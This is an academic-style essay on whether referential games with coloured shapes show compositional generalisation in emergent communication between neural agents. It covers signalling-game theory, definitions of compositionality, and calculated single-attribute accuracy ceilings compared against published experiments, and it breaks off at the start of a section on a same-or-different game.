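# Can referential games with coloured shapes show compositional generalisation in emergent communication?

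## Referential games and the argument about colour

Emergent communication is a branch of AI research in which neural networks that start without a shared language must exchange messages to solve a task together. Researchers then study the code the networks develop. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, give two reasons for this work. It may help explain how human language evolved, and it may lead to machines that solve problems by communicating with each other and with people.

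The referential game is the best-known task of this kind, according to Brandizzi's *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (2023). One network, the sender, describes an object, and another, the receiver, must pick it out of several candidates. The game is still in use. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) has a population of agents play it, and *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives it to models already trained on human language. The dispute here is about agents that start with no language.

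Many of the experiments use pictures of coloured shapes. Agents often score well, even on pairings of colour and shape that never occurred in training. Researchers have read such scores as evidence that the invented language is compositional, with the meaning of each message built from the meanings of its parts. The objection is that a language that names only the colour might score nearly as well.

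### One round of the game

Suppose the sender receives a picture of a red sphere. It has an alphabet of five symbols, numbered 0 to 4, and sends the two-symbol message 3 1. The receiver gets this message and two pictures in random order, the red sphere (the target) and a blue box (the distractor). Only the message indicates which picture the sender had. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the receiver points to the sphere and 0 if it points to the box. The game repeats with new objects for many thousands of rounds.

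The round doesn't show that 3 means "red" and 1 means "sphere", because it would have gone just as well if 3 1 as a whole meant anything red, or any sphere. Replacing the blue box with a red one would separate these readings, since a receiver that knew only "red" would then have to guess.

Versions of the game differ in what the sender sees and what the receiver must do. In an early neural version, from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), the sender saw both images and sent a single symbol. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) uses a common later form, in which the sender sees only the target and the receiver chooses among three images. In the reconstruction game, which *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) defines formally, the receiver has no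 candidates and must rebuild every attribute of the sender's input from the message, so it has to guess the shape whenever the sender leaves it out.

### Lewis's signalling game

All these games descend from one that David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to defend the idea that words have their meanings by convention against the worry that people would have needed words already to agree on the first ones. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises it, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it lasts because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, retell Lewis's example of Paul Revere's lanterns. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming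 by land and two if by sea, and Revere prepares accordingly, though the reverse code would have worked equally well.

Skyrms (2008) defines the game in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. Nature picks one of N states. The sender observes the state and sends one of N signals. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. A sender's strategy is a function from states to signals, and a receiver's is a function from signals to acts. Lewis called a pair of strategies that always produces the right act a signalling system. With three states there are six signalling systems, one for each way of assigning the three signals to the three states, and nothing in the game favours one over the others.

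The players can also get stuck in a partial pooling equilibrium, where several states share one signal, the receiver responds with the best single act available, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A colour-only language pools states in this way, with one message for red spheres, red boxes and red cylinders. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) drew the connection to pooling in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, where their agents gave many objects the same message.

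Pooling reduces success much less in a referential game than in Lewis's original game. With 40 equally likely objects in eight colours and one signal per colour, a receiver in Lewis's game would succeed at most one time in five, because each object has its own right act. In a referential game the receiver sees the candidates, so a message meaning "red" is ambiguous only if a distractor is also red.

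Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. Skyrms later dropped that assumption, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain that even without it, natural selection, imitation, and trial and error can all stabilise this kind of signalling. Neural networks trained on reward learn by a form of trial and error.

### How the agents work and what trains them

The agents of Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues are fairly typical. The sender uses a convolutional network, a standard design for image processing, to turn its image into a vector of numbers. A recurrent network, which produces sequences one element at a time, takes that vector and assigns a probability to every symbol in the alphabet. The sender draws a symbol from these probabilities, feeds it back into the recurrent network, and repeats until it draws a stop symbol or reaches the maximum length. The receiver,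 which shares no weights with the sender, has a convolutional network for the candidates and a recurrent network for the message. It takes the dot product of the message vector with each candidate's vector, converts the results into probabilities, and points to a candidate.

The symbols have no meaning at first, and the agents learn how to use them only from how well they do in the game. Networks normally learn by passing an error signal backwards through every step of the computation, but a discrete symbol blocks that signal. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a software toolkit for such games, offers the two usual ways around this.

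One is REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule. In the version that Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues used, the agents adjust their weights so as to increase, for each round,

R × [log p(message) + log p(choice)]

where R is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, and the two probabilities are those the agents gave to what they actually did. A win makes the same message and the same choice likelier next time. A loss contributes nothing, apart from a separate term that keeps the agents exploring.

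The other is the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. During training it replaces the drawn symbol with a blend of all symbols, in which symbol i has the weight

y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Here p_i is the sender's probability for symbol i, g_i is random noise, and τ is a temperature. Lowering τ brings the blend closer to a single symbol. Because the blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, gradients of the receiver's error can pass back to the sender.

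In *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018) give each agent one network for both speaking and listening. The speaker builds a message by adding whichever symbol makes its own network most confident that the message fits the image. Training changes only the listener's weights, and the only training signal is whether the listener's decision was correct.

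Under all three methods, a win by colour alone counts as much as a win by colour and shape. Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that agents develop "a code that is sufficient to solve the task at hand", and call it wishful thinking to hope that the code will have other desirable properties.

### Why coloured shapes

The early game of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni used photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as cats and apples. Photographs make the test realistic, but they are poorly suited to studying composition because there is no agreed way to divide "cat" into parts. There is an agreed way to divide "red sphere" into a colour and a shape.

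Choi and colleagues say they chose two factors, colour and shape, to analyse the outcome with "full control of the experiment". They used a physics simulator to render eight colours and five shapes, giving 40 kinds of object, with 100 images of each. Position, apparent size and orientation vary between images, so the agents cannot easily win by matching pixels. With so few kinds of object, a researcher can list every possible meaning and compare each message with the colour and shape it should convey. The researcher can also easily withhold red spheres from training while leaving in red boxes and blue spheres, and then see what the agents do when shown a red sphere.

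Coloured shapes are also convenient. *TexRel* (Perkins, 2021) presents a dataset of this kind as more realistic than lists of symbols but still quick to train on. *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) describes ShapeWorld, a generator of coloured shapes, as widely used in the field. ShapeWorld also supplied the images for *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021). Some researchers don't use images. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), each object is a string of twelve numbers, eight for the colour and four for the shape, so the agents receive the two attributes already separated.

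| Work | Colours × shapes | Input | Receiver's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 8 × 5 | Images | Judge whether its own image shows the sender's object |
| Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues | 8 × 5 (5 × 5 in one variant) | Images | Pick the target from 2 or 20 candidates |
| *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* | 8 × 4 | Attribute vectors | Pick the target from 5 candidates |
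| Mu and Goodman | 6 × 5 | Images | Sort 20 images into targets and distractors |

Choi and colleagues use a same-or-different judgement rather than a choice among candidates, but the argument about colour applies in the same way.

### The argument in four premises

The usual inference runs from success on new combinations to composition. Lazaridou and Baroni point out what it takes for granted, namely that a language has to be compositional in order to generalise. Choi and colleagues put their own case more cautiously. They treat orderly messages and success on new objects as necessary conditions for compositionality, which leaves open whether a language could meet both and still not be compositional. The argument about colour combines points that several groups have made separately:

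1. One attribute is enough for a high score. If the distractors are random, most of them differ from the target in colour, and a language that names only the colour wins those rounds.
2. Agents do settle on one attribute, often colour.
3. Tests on unseen combinations need not expose this.
4. Scores for structure in the messages need not expose it either.

Therefore, success with coloured shapes does not by itself show compositional generalisation.

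The conclusion is about evidence and does not rule out agents that really compose. Carmeli and colleagues doubt that games with a single target can produce compositionality, but they report that their own agents achieve it after a different kind of training.

Whether one attribute is enough depends on how the experimenters draw the rounds. For any given game, one can calculate the single-attribute ceiling, which is the best accuracy the agents could reach if their messages carried only one attribute. If the agents score clearly above it, the premise that one attribute is enough fails for that game, and a pure colour language cannot explain their accuracy. Refuting the premise more broadly would require showing that commonly used designs have low ceilings.

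Agents may not take a shortcut just because it exists, so the claim about what they settle on needs observation. Choi and colleagues noticed their agents ignoring shape in early runs, and Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues saw agents lean towards colour in some of their games. Evidence against the claim would be agents that train on ordinary random rounds and consistently, across runs, send different messages for a red sphere and a red box, with receivers that act on the difference. Agents that preferred shape, or the object's position in the picture, would be weaker evidence against it. They would show that colour is not special, but a language that names only position is no more compositional than one that names only colour.

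The premise about unseen combinations relies on the fact that a red sphere may be new to agents that have already seen other red things. The sender can send its usual message for red things, and the receiver can pick the red candidate. Mu and Goodman likewise warn that accuracy on unseen concepts does not necessarily indicate systematic communication. The premise is only that a language need not be compositional to pass such a test, so a full refutation would have to prove that no language without composition can pass. A particular experiment is easier to defend, because its authors can show that the new red sphere appeared beside red boxes and blue spheres, so the receiver could not identify it by colour or shape alone. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) suggests another defence. Languages that generalise may be compositional after all, but vary so much in how they express the same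 thing that earlier analyses missed the pattern. If so, passing the test would be better evidence of composition than the objection implies.

The most common measure of structure is topographic similarity, the rank correlation between distances among meanings and distances among their messages. A colour-only language gets a positive score because it gives the same message to objects that share a colour, such as a red sphere and a red box. Refuting the premise would require calculating the score of the best single-attribute language on the same grid and showing that the agents' languages score well above it.

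*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a game about a professor's clothes in which one signal distinguishes dress from suit and another distinguishes red from blue. The signals look perfectly compositional, but the receiver in the standard model learns a response to each pair of signals as a whole, so if one signal is missing, it can't use the other. A convincing refutation would therefore also include a receiver that can respond sensibly to one signal when the other is missing.

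## What compositional generalisation means on a grid of coloured shapes

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the meaning of a complex expression in a compositional language depends only on its parts and its syntactic structure. Someone who knows "red", "sphere" and how English joins adjectives to nouns can therefore understand "red sphere" without being taught it. This definition rules out very few of the codes that neural networks invent. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, find it "so general as to be vacuous" for their purposes, because even a code they designed to be opaque satisfies it. The definition also doesn't specify what agents can do with a compositional language.

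### Three claims

Suppose two agents have trained on red boxes, blue spheres and other coloured shapes, but never on a red sphere. They then win most rounds in which a red sphere is the target. Someone who reports that they "generalise compositionally" may be claiming up to three things:

- Stable parts: the messages contain parts that keep their meaning from one message to the next, such as a symbol that goes with everything red.
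- Success: the agents win rounds with combinations they have never seen.
- Recombination: the agents win those rounds because the sender joins a part for red to a part for sphere, and the receiver works out the target from the two.

Only recombination is compositional generalisation, and neither stable parts nor success guarantees it.

A language can have stable parts while its users fail on new combinations. The receiver may have learned a response to each whole message, as in Freeborn's game about a professor's clothes, and then it cannot interpret a new message even if both symbols are familiar. Generalisation also depends on the receiver's task. Kharitonov and Baroni replaced the sender with a fixed rule, so that they knew exactly what every symbol meant. Each object had two attributes with 31 possible values each, and the two symbols of a message gave one attribute's value each, in a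 fixed order. They trained a neural receiver on four fifths of the combinations. When it had to output the two values, it was right on 97% of the unseen combinations. When it had to output their difference and their sum (wrapping round at 31) from the same messages, it learned the training combinations perfectly but was right on 6% of the unseen ones.

Agents can also succeed without recombining anything, as when colour alone identifies the red sphere. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in animal research. In one task, an animal sees a pair of items, say two red shapes, and must choose another pair that shows the same relation, such as two blue shapes rather than a red one and a blue one. Researchers took success as evidence that some species understand "same" and "different", but later experiments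 found that certain animals were responding only to how varied the items were. Vegner and colleagues conclude that a score is evidence of an ability only if the task requires that ability. Even then, they would want to examine the network's internal representations, because systematic behaviour need not come from systematic representations.

One way to look for recombination is to shuffle some of the symbols in messages and measure what the receiver can still recover. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, did this in a reconstruction game with two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three symbols. They kept the symbol in one position and shuffled the others between messages. For one pair of agents, the third symbol alone let the receiver recover the first attribute 89% of the time and the second 1%. The second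 symbol alone gave 68% for the second attribute and 1% for the first, so these two positions worked largely independently. The first symbol was nearly useless by itself, but it raised accuracy on either attribute to 100% when combined with the symbol that mainly encoded it. For another pair of agents, no single symbol gave more than 8% for either attribute. Both pairs were right more than 99% of the time with intact messages, so accuracy alone did not reveal the difference.

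### Five toy languages

The five small languages below show how some of these claims can hold without others on a grid of three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (sphere, box, cylinder). Each of the nine objects has 100 images that differ in position, size and angle.

- Colour-only: the message is a single symbol, *a* for red, *b* for green or *c* for blue.
- One word per object: each object has its own two-symbol message, and the assignment follows no rule. Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Understanding "Compositionality" in Research on Language Emergence*, describe such languages as holistic, since only the complete message has a meaning.
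- Colour plus shape: the first symbol gives the colour, again *a*, *b* or *c*, and the second gives the shape, *x* for sphere, *y* for box or *z* for cylinder.
- Colour plus shape with synonyms: every word has an alternative. Red can also be *d*, green *e* and blue *f*, while sphere can also be *u*, box *v* and cylinder *w*. The colour still comes first. For each message the sender picks one of the two colour words and one of the two shape words at random, with equal odds.
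- One message per image: each of the 900 images has its own number between 000 and 899, handed out at random.

| Object | Colour-only | One word per object | Colour plus shape | With synonyms | One message per image (two of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | a | bz | ax | ax, au, dx, du | 417, 052 |
| Red box | a | cz | ay | ay, av, dy, dv | 868, 203 |
| Red cylinder | a | by | az | az, aw, dz, dw | 139, 640 |
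| Green sphere | b | ay | bx | bx, bu, ex, eu | 725, 011 |
| Green box | b | cx | by | by, bv, ey, ev | 390, 556 |
| Green cylinder | b | ax | bz | bz, bw, ez, ew | 084, 871 |
| Blue sphere | c | cy | cx | cx, cu, fx, fu | 612, 248 |
| Blue box | c | az | cy | cy, cv, fy, fv | 307, 793 |
| Blue cylinder | c | bx | cz | cz, cw, fz, fw | 465, 126 |

The language with one word per object and the language with colour plus shape use the same nine strings and differ only in which string refers to which object. Someone who saw only the list of messages could not tell the two languages apart.

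Suppose the agents train in each language on the other eight objects and then see a red sphere for the first time, beside one distractor.

In the colour-only language, the sender sends *a* for the new object, the same message it has used for red boxes and red cylinders. The receiver has to guess only if the distractor is a red box or a red cylinder.

With one word per object, the sender cannot derive *bz* from the other eight messages. If it sent *bz* anyway, the receiver could not work out the meaning from *b* and *z*, because *b* has begun the messages for both a red cylinder and a blue cylinder, and *z* has ended those for both a red box and a blue box. The receiver could still choose correctly by elimination, because the red sphere is the only object missing from training and the receiver knows the word for every possible distractor. If it saw a blue box and heard a word other than *az*,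 it could choose the other picture. A receiver that did this consistently would win every round with an unseen combination without using the parts of the message.

Recombination is possible when a language has one symbol for colour and another for shape. The sender has used *a* for red boxes and red cylinders and *x* for green and blue spheres, so it can produce *ax* for the unseen red sphere. A receiver that has learned the two symbols separately picks the red sphere against any distractor, including a red box. Success depends on the receiver as well as the language, because a receiver that had memorised the eight training messages as wholes would do no better than if each object had its own word.

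Synonyms make this harder to learn, but it is still possible. All four messages for the red sphere are new, but the receiver can understand each of them if it has learned from red boxes and cylinders that *a* and *d* both mean red, and likewise for *x* and *u*. *Information Structure in Mappings* compares this with English, where "loves", "adores" and "fancies" mean roughly the same and all combine freely with the rest of a sentence. It also finds other irregularities just as harmless. A word such as "bank" can have several meanings, which people distinguish by context. Basque speakers can order the words of a sentence in more than one way. "Went" combines an action and a tense that "goed" would keep separate, and people still build sentences with it. A definition that required one fixed symbol for each value would exclude much of ordinary language.

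If the agents use one message per image, they can identify the red sphere only by guessing or by elimination. They would have the same trouble with a new picture of a red box, even though they know red boxes well, because a message that only numbers a picture carries no information about what pictures of the same object have in common.

Kharitonov and Baroni propose a stricter notion than the philosophical one, which they call naïve compositionality, in which each symbol refers to exactly one element of the input, whatever other symbols accompany it. Taken symbol by symbol, the colour-only language meets this condition, since *a* always means red. But it has no symbol for shape, so it cannot combine a colour symbol with a shape symbol. To describe a red sphere compositionally, a language needs stable parts for both attributes.

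### A red sphere is only a conjunction

Even the language with colour plus shape composes in a very simple way. A red sphere is anything that is both red and a sphere, so *ax* means the intersection of the set of red things and the set of spheres. Steinert-Threlkeld, in *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality*, calls a language trivially compositional if its users always interpret complex expressions by intersection.

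Much of natural language doesn't combine meanings by intersection. A small elephant is an elephant, but "small" here means small for an elephant, so the animal doesn't belong to a general class of small things. In Steinert-Threlkeld's example, Jakub can be a skillful rock climber and also a cook without being a skillful cook. If "skillful" named a set of people independently of the noun, he would have to be a skillful cook too. Animal calls may provide simpler cases. On one analysis, Campbell's monkeys have an eagle call, *hok*, and a general alert, *krak*, and can add *-oo* to either to signal a weaker disturbance. The suffix modifies the call and has no separate meaning to intersect with it.

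Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, add "biggest apple" and "good cook" to these examples, and expect that a language about shapes and colours would probably be trivially compositional. Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi point out that in ordinary speech the meaning of "red" changes between "red apple" and "red brick". On the grid its meaning stays the same, because the experimenter gives spheres and boxes the same red.

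Word order can also change meaning. "A car hit a tree" and "a tree hit a car" contain the same words but describe different events, and a listener who only intersected events involving cars with events involving trees could not tell which was meant. On the grid, reversing the two parts of "red sphere" does not describe a different object. A language there may use a fixed order, but only to show which symbol gives the colour and which gives the shape.

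The psychologists and philosophers who made this kind of structure central were thinking of cases where the parts can swap roles. As Vegner and colleagues explain, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and took this as evidence that human thought has structured representations. In 1994 Hadley called a learner weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of familiar words, with each word in a position where the learner has already met it, and strongly systematic if it can also handle words in positions where it has never met them. Testing a learner on a red sphere after it has seen red boxes and blue spheres tests only weak systematicity, because "red" has the same role as before. Vegner and colleagues say the same of image datasets that vary independent properties, in which a colour always belongs to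 the inside of a shape and never to its outline. By that standard, a red outline would be a harder test for agents that had seen only red fillings.

Steinert-Threlkeld also proves that many signalling games can produce nothing beyond intersection. The proof makes three assumptions: the agents communicate about a fixed set of states, success means identifying the right state exactly, and every message is a sequence of the same length. Let *f* be the sender's rule, which turns an object into a message, and *g* the receiver's rule, which turns the message back into an object. If the receiver always recovers the right object, then for every two-symbol message *m* that the sender uses,

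{g(m)} = f₁⁻¹(m₁) ∩ f₂⁻¹(m₂)

Here f₁⁻¹(m₁) is the set of objects whose messages have m₁ in first position, and f₂⁻¹(m₂) is the set whose messages have m₂ in second position. The right object must belong to both sets. If another object also belonged to both, the sender would use one message for two objects, and the receiver would be wrong about one of them.

For *ax* in the language with colour plus shape, the formula gives the overlap of red things and spheres. It also holds for the language with one word per object. There, *b* comes first for the red sphere, the red cylinder and the blue cylinder, and *z* comes second for the red sphere, the red box and the blue box. Only the red sphere is in both sets, so *bz* counts as a trivially compositional message. The theorem therefore limits what these games can produce, but intersection is a weak requirement when the sets can be arbitrary. Korbak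 and colleagues make the related point that any language may count as compositional if the definition doesn't restrict how parts may combine. The message *ax* is useful for an unseen object because its two sets, all the red things and all the spheres, are *natural* ones, which the agents can extend to a new member.

The theorem doesn't apply to the colour-only language because that language never identifies an object exactly. A referential game permits this, since the receiver only has to tell the target from the distractors. Breaking other assumptions of the theorem allows richer composition. Korbak and colleagues describe a language for coloured circles and boxes in which *x* means box and *!x* means "not a box", hence circle. Its messages vary in length, and its composition is non-trivial because no set of objects could be the meaning of *!*. Coloured shapes can thus support more than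 conjunction in principle, but the usual game gives the agents no reason to go beyond it. Steinert-Threlkeld instead varies the set of objects from round to round and makes the target an extreme case, such as the largest or the darkest, so that one symbol can name a scale and another can pick out its top or bottom.

### Whether generalisation needs compositional messages

Researchers disagree about whether agents need compositional messages to generalise. Some of the disagreement is about experiments, but much of it is about what "compositional" means.

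The opaque code that Kharitonov and Baroni designed is a good test case. On the toy grid, the colours red, green and blue are numbered 0, 1 and 2, as are the shapes sphere, box and cylinder. The first symbol is the colour minus the shape and the second is the colour plus the shape, both wrapping round at 3. A red sphere becomes 0 0, a green box 0 2 and a blue cylinder 0 1. A 0 in first position is shared by one object of each colour and shape, so it doesn't identify either by itself, but the two symbols together identify the object exactly. In the original experiment with 31 values, receivers of this code were right on 97% of unseen combinations when their task was to output the difference and the sum, but on only 8 to 10% when it was to output the two original values.

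Kharitonov and Baroni classify the code as non-compositional because neither symbol stands for a value of one attribute. Korbak and colleagues list the same code as an example of non-trivial compositionality because its symbols refer to complex properties built from basic ones. The code also meets the assumptions of Steinert-Threlkeld's theorem, which makes it trivially compositional. Each description is correct under its own definition. The code has stable parts, but they stand for sums and differences, so they help a receiver only if it needs sums and differences.

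Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi trace some of the confusion to a change in the meaning of "compositionality". Philosophers and linguists mostly ask how the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole, and contrast compositionality with dependence on context. Researchers on language evolution ask whether the forms contain reusable pieces, and contrast compositional languages with holistic ones. A code could therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other.

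Generalisation does not require compositional messages, if "compositional" is defined narrowly to mean that each symbol stands for one value regardless of context. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude this from languages that agents developed themselves. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers might drop compositionality as a goal and aim directly for languages that are quick to learn and generalise well.

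*Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) scores messages in the usual ways but uses a harder test of generalisation. It argues that a random sample of held-out combinations is too easy, because the agents have seen each value in many other combinations. When they have seen a value in only a few, it finds that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation. On the toy grid, the equivalent would be to train the agents with red only on boxes, then test them on red spheres and red cylinders. Two groups of researchers can therefore agree on how to measure the messages but disagree on whether compositionality matters, because they define generalisation differently.

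Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2022), in *Meta-Referential Games to Learn Compositional Learning Behaviours*, distinguish linguistic compositionality, which is a property of the messages, from compositional behaviour, which is the ability to generalise to new combinations of components the agents have trained on. This distinction avoids confusing messages that have stable parts with success on new combinations, but it doesn't show whether the agents succeed by recombining those parts. Showing that requires evidence like that obtained by Chaabouni and colleagues, who shuffled symbols.

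*Information Structure in Mappings* goes furthest in the other direction and takes generalisation as the indication that a language is compositional. Any language that generalises is then compositional by definition, however irregular its messages. This definition is fairly reliable in the reconstruction games the paper studies, where a receiver that learns only the colour has to guess the shape. It is much less reliable in a referential game, because the colour-only language, which has no word for spheres, would still count as compositional whenever colour alone is enough to tell the target from the distractors.

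## How far naming the colour alone gets the agents

The share of rounds agents can win by naming only the colour depends on the number of candidates, the number of colours and how the experimenters choose the distractors. We can therefore calculate it before any agents are trained, then compare it with the accuracy they reach and the messages they send.

### Calculating the single-attribute ceiling

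Suppose the receiver sees K candidates, each equally likely to have any of n colours, and the message names only the target's colour. The receiver's best strategy is to discard every candidate of another colour and guess among the rest.

In a round with two red candidates, two blue and one green, the receiver is right half the time if the target is red or blue, and always right if it is green. Each candidate is equally likely to be the target, so the average accuracy is (½ + ½ + ½ + ½ + 1)/5, or three fifths. Each colour contributes 1 to that sum however many candidates share it, so accuracy in any round is the number of different colours on display divided by the number of candidates.

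A given colour is missing from all K candidates with probability (1 − 1/n)^K, so the average number of colours on display is n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^K). Dividing by K gives the ceiling:

(1 − (1 − 1/n)^K) / (K/n)

With 5 colours and 2 candidates, naming the colour alone gives a maximum accuracy of (1 − 0.8²)/0.4, or 90%, because the distractor shares the target's colour in one round out of five and the receiver loses half of those rounds. With 8 colours and 2 candidates, the maximum is (1 − 0.875²)/0.25, or 93.75%. With 8 colours and 20 candidates, it drops to about 37%, since two or three distractors usually share the target's colour.

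| What the message names | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| One of 5 values | 90% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| One of 8 values | 93.75% | 77.9% | 37.2% | 0.8% |
| One of 40 pairs of colour and shape | 98.75% | 95.1% | 79.5% | 4.0% |

Even when a message names both colour and shape, accuracy stays below 100%, because in a game with images a distractor may be another picture of the same kind of object.

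The formula assumes random candidates, as Carmeli and colleagues still do when they define the classical referential game. Its result is slightly too low when the pool of objects is small and no object can appear twice in a round. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* uses 8 colours, 4 shapes and 5 candidates, for which the formula gives 77.9%. If the five candidates are always different objects, only 3 of the 31 distractors share the target's colour, and the ceiling rises to 81.9%.

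Naming one attribute is enough for a high score in some games but not in others. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a survey of about ten years of research, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) found games with anywhere from no distractors to thousands. A colour-only language does very well with two candidates but is nearly useless with a thousand.

### Four games with the same shapes

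Lazaridou and colleagues ran four versions of the referential game on images each showing one object, in one of eight colours and one of five shapes. The floor colour and the object's location also varied.

- Game A had 20 candidates, and both agents saw the same picture of the target.
- Game B had 2 candidates, and both agents again saw the same picture.
- Game C had 2 candidates, but the target appeared in a different place in the receiver's picture, so its location was no help.
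- Game D was like game C with only five of the eight colours, so that there were as many colours as shapes.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a player that could recognise an attribute perfectly. It discarded every candidate that did not match the target on that attribute and picked at random among the rest, which is the strategy the formula is based on. The table compares the agents' accuracy on test images with the simulated player's scores.

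| Game | Different messages | Agents | Colour alone | Shape alone | Position alone | Colour and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,068 | 93.6% | 37.2% | 24.8% | 69.3% | 80.4% |
| B | 13 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| C | 8 | 85.7% | 93.2% | 90.1% | – | 98.8% |
| D | 5 | 89.9% | 89.6% | 89.2% | – | 98.5% |

The simulated colour scores agree closely with the formula, which gives 37.2% for game A, 93.75% for games B and C, and 90% for game D. The small differences are about as large as chance would produce when each score is averaged over 1,000 simulations.

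Game D is the clearest case of a colour-only language. The agents used five messages, one for each colour, and their accuracy of 89.9% was almost exactly that of the perfect colour classifier. Naming the shape as well would have raised accuracy by nearly nine points, but the messages did not distinguish shapes. Naming only the shape would have given about the same accuracy as naming only the colour, so accuracy does not explain why the agents used colour.

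In game C the agents used eight messages, mainly to describe colour. They did this imperfectly, reaching only 85.7% accuracy where a perfect colour classifier would reach 93.2%. Accuracy below this ceiling is therefore not evidence that agents are doing something other than naming colours.

In Game B, the agents' 13 messages did not visibly follow any attribute of the objects, and topographic similarity was close to zero, at 0.006. Their accuracy was still within a fraction of a point of the colour classifier's, so matching the classifier's accuracy does not establish that agents are naming colours.

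The match is possible because the formula does not depend on what the objects in a group have in common. A sender that sorted the images into eight equal groups by brightness, or by some pattern no person would notice, would also allow 93.75% accuracy. If the receiver knows the code perfectly, accuracy with two candidates depends only on how often both would get the same message. An accuracy of 93.4% means that this happens in about 13% of rounds, close to the 12.5% in which the candidates share a colour. A score equal to the colour ceiling is therefore evidence of how finely the sender sorts the objects, but finding out what it sorts them by requires examining the messages.

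The same arithmetic applies to objects other than coloured shapes. In another experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues gave agents lists of attributes for 363 things, such as animals and vehicles, with five candidates per round and messages of at most two symbols. The agents used only 31 messages, about one for every 11 or 12 things, and won 92.0% of training rounds. If the 31 messages had divided the things evenly, the agents could have won 93.8% according to the formula. Lazaridou and colleagues suspected that agents struggle to abandon such ambiguous codes during training because they already win so often with them, at least when the distractors are not chosen to expose the ambiguity.

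### What the agents needed in game A

Naming colour alone cannot explain the agents' result in game A. They reached 93.6%, two and a half times the maximum possible with colour alone and well above the scores for shape and position.

Composing colour with shape cannot explain the agents' success either. Describing both perfectly would win only about 80% of rounds, because the 20 candidates often include a second picture of, say, a red sphere. The agents must have conveyed something else. Lazaridou and colleagues found that the beginning of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position.

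The simulated player scored only 69.3% from position, but it knew the position only coarsely, as Lazaridou and colleagues had divided each coordinate into three bins. By the formula, 69.3% corresponds to about 25 equally likely places. A sender that could distinguish 144 places, as on a 12 by 12 grid, would allow a score of about 93.7% without mentioning colour or shape. The agents had more than enough messages to distinguish that many places, though they may also have combined a rougher position with the shape, which would give 92.1%.

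To exclude every language that names a single attribute, researchers therefore have to calculate the ceiling for the most informative attribute, not just for colour. They have to consider even attributes, such as location, that they may have varied only to make the images less uniform. They also have to allow for agents that distinguish more values of an attribute than the researchers' categories do.

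### What the senders' networks registered

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested which attributes the senders had learned to detect in images. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute from the vector of numbers that each sender computed from an image. High accuracy means the attribute is easy to read off from the vector.

| Attribute | Chance | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D |
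|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12% | 24.7% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 82.0% |
| Shape | 20% | 90.2% | 41.2% | 43.5% | 47.1% |
| Position | 20% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| Floor colour | 33% | 36.4% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 42.3% |

Colour was hard to recover in game A and much easier in the games with two candidates, and the reverse was true of shape. So the agents' networks learned different things from the same kind of images, depending on the game. This is consistent with the messages in game D, where colour was more prominent in the sender's vector than in any other game.

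The probes are less reliable as a guide to what the messages mean, because they can show that the sender has information but not that it sends it. In games C and D, position was easy to read from the vector, even though it was useless for the task and the messages described colour. In game D, the probe recovered colour only 82% of the time, yet the messages sorted the objects by colour perfectly, so the sender could evidently use information that a linear probe missed. The probe also recovered shape well above chance, but no information about shape reached the receiver.

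Two of these four games support the claim that agents settle on colour. Training was unstable, and some runs never converged. But Lazaridou and colleagues found that the kind of language depended mostly on how they set up the game, which makes it less likely that the colour language in game D was an accident of one run.

### A same-or-different game

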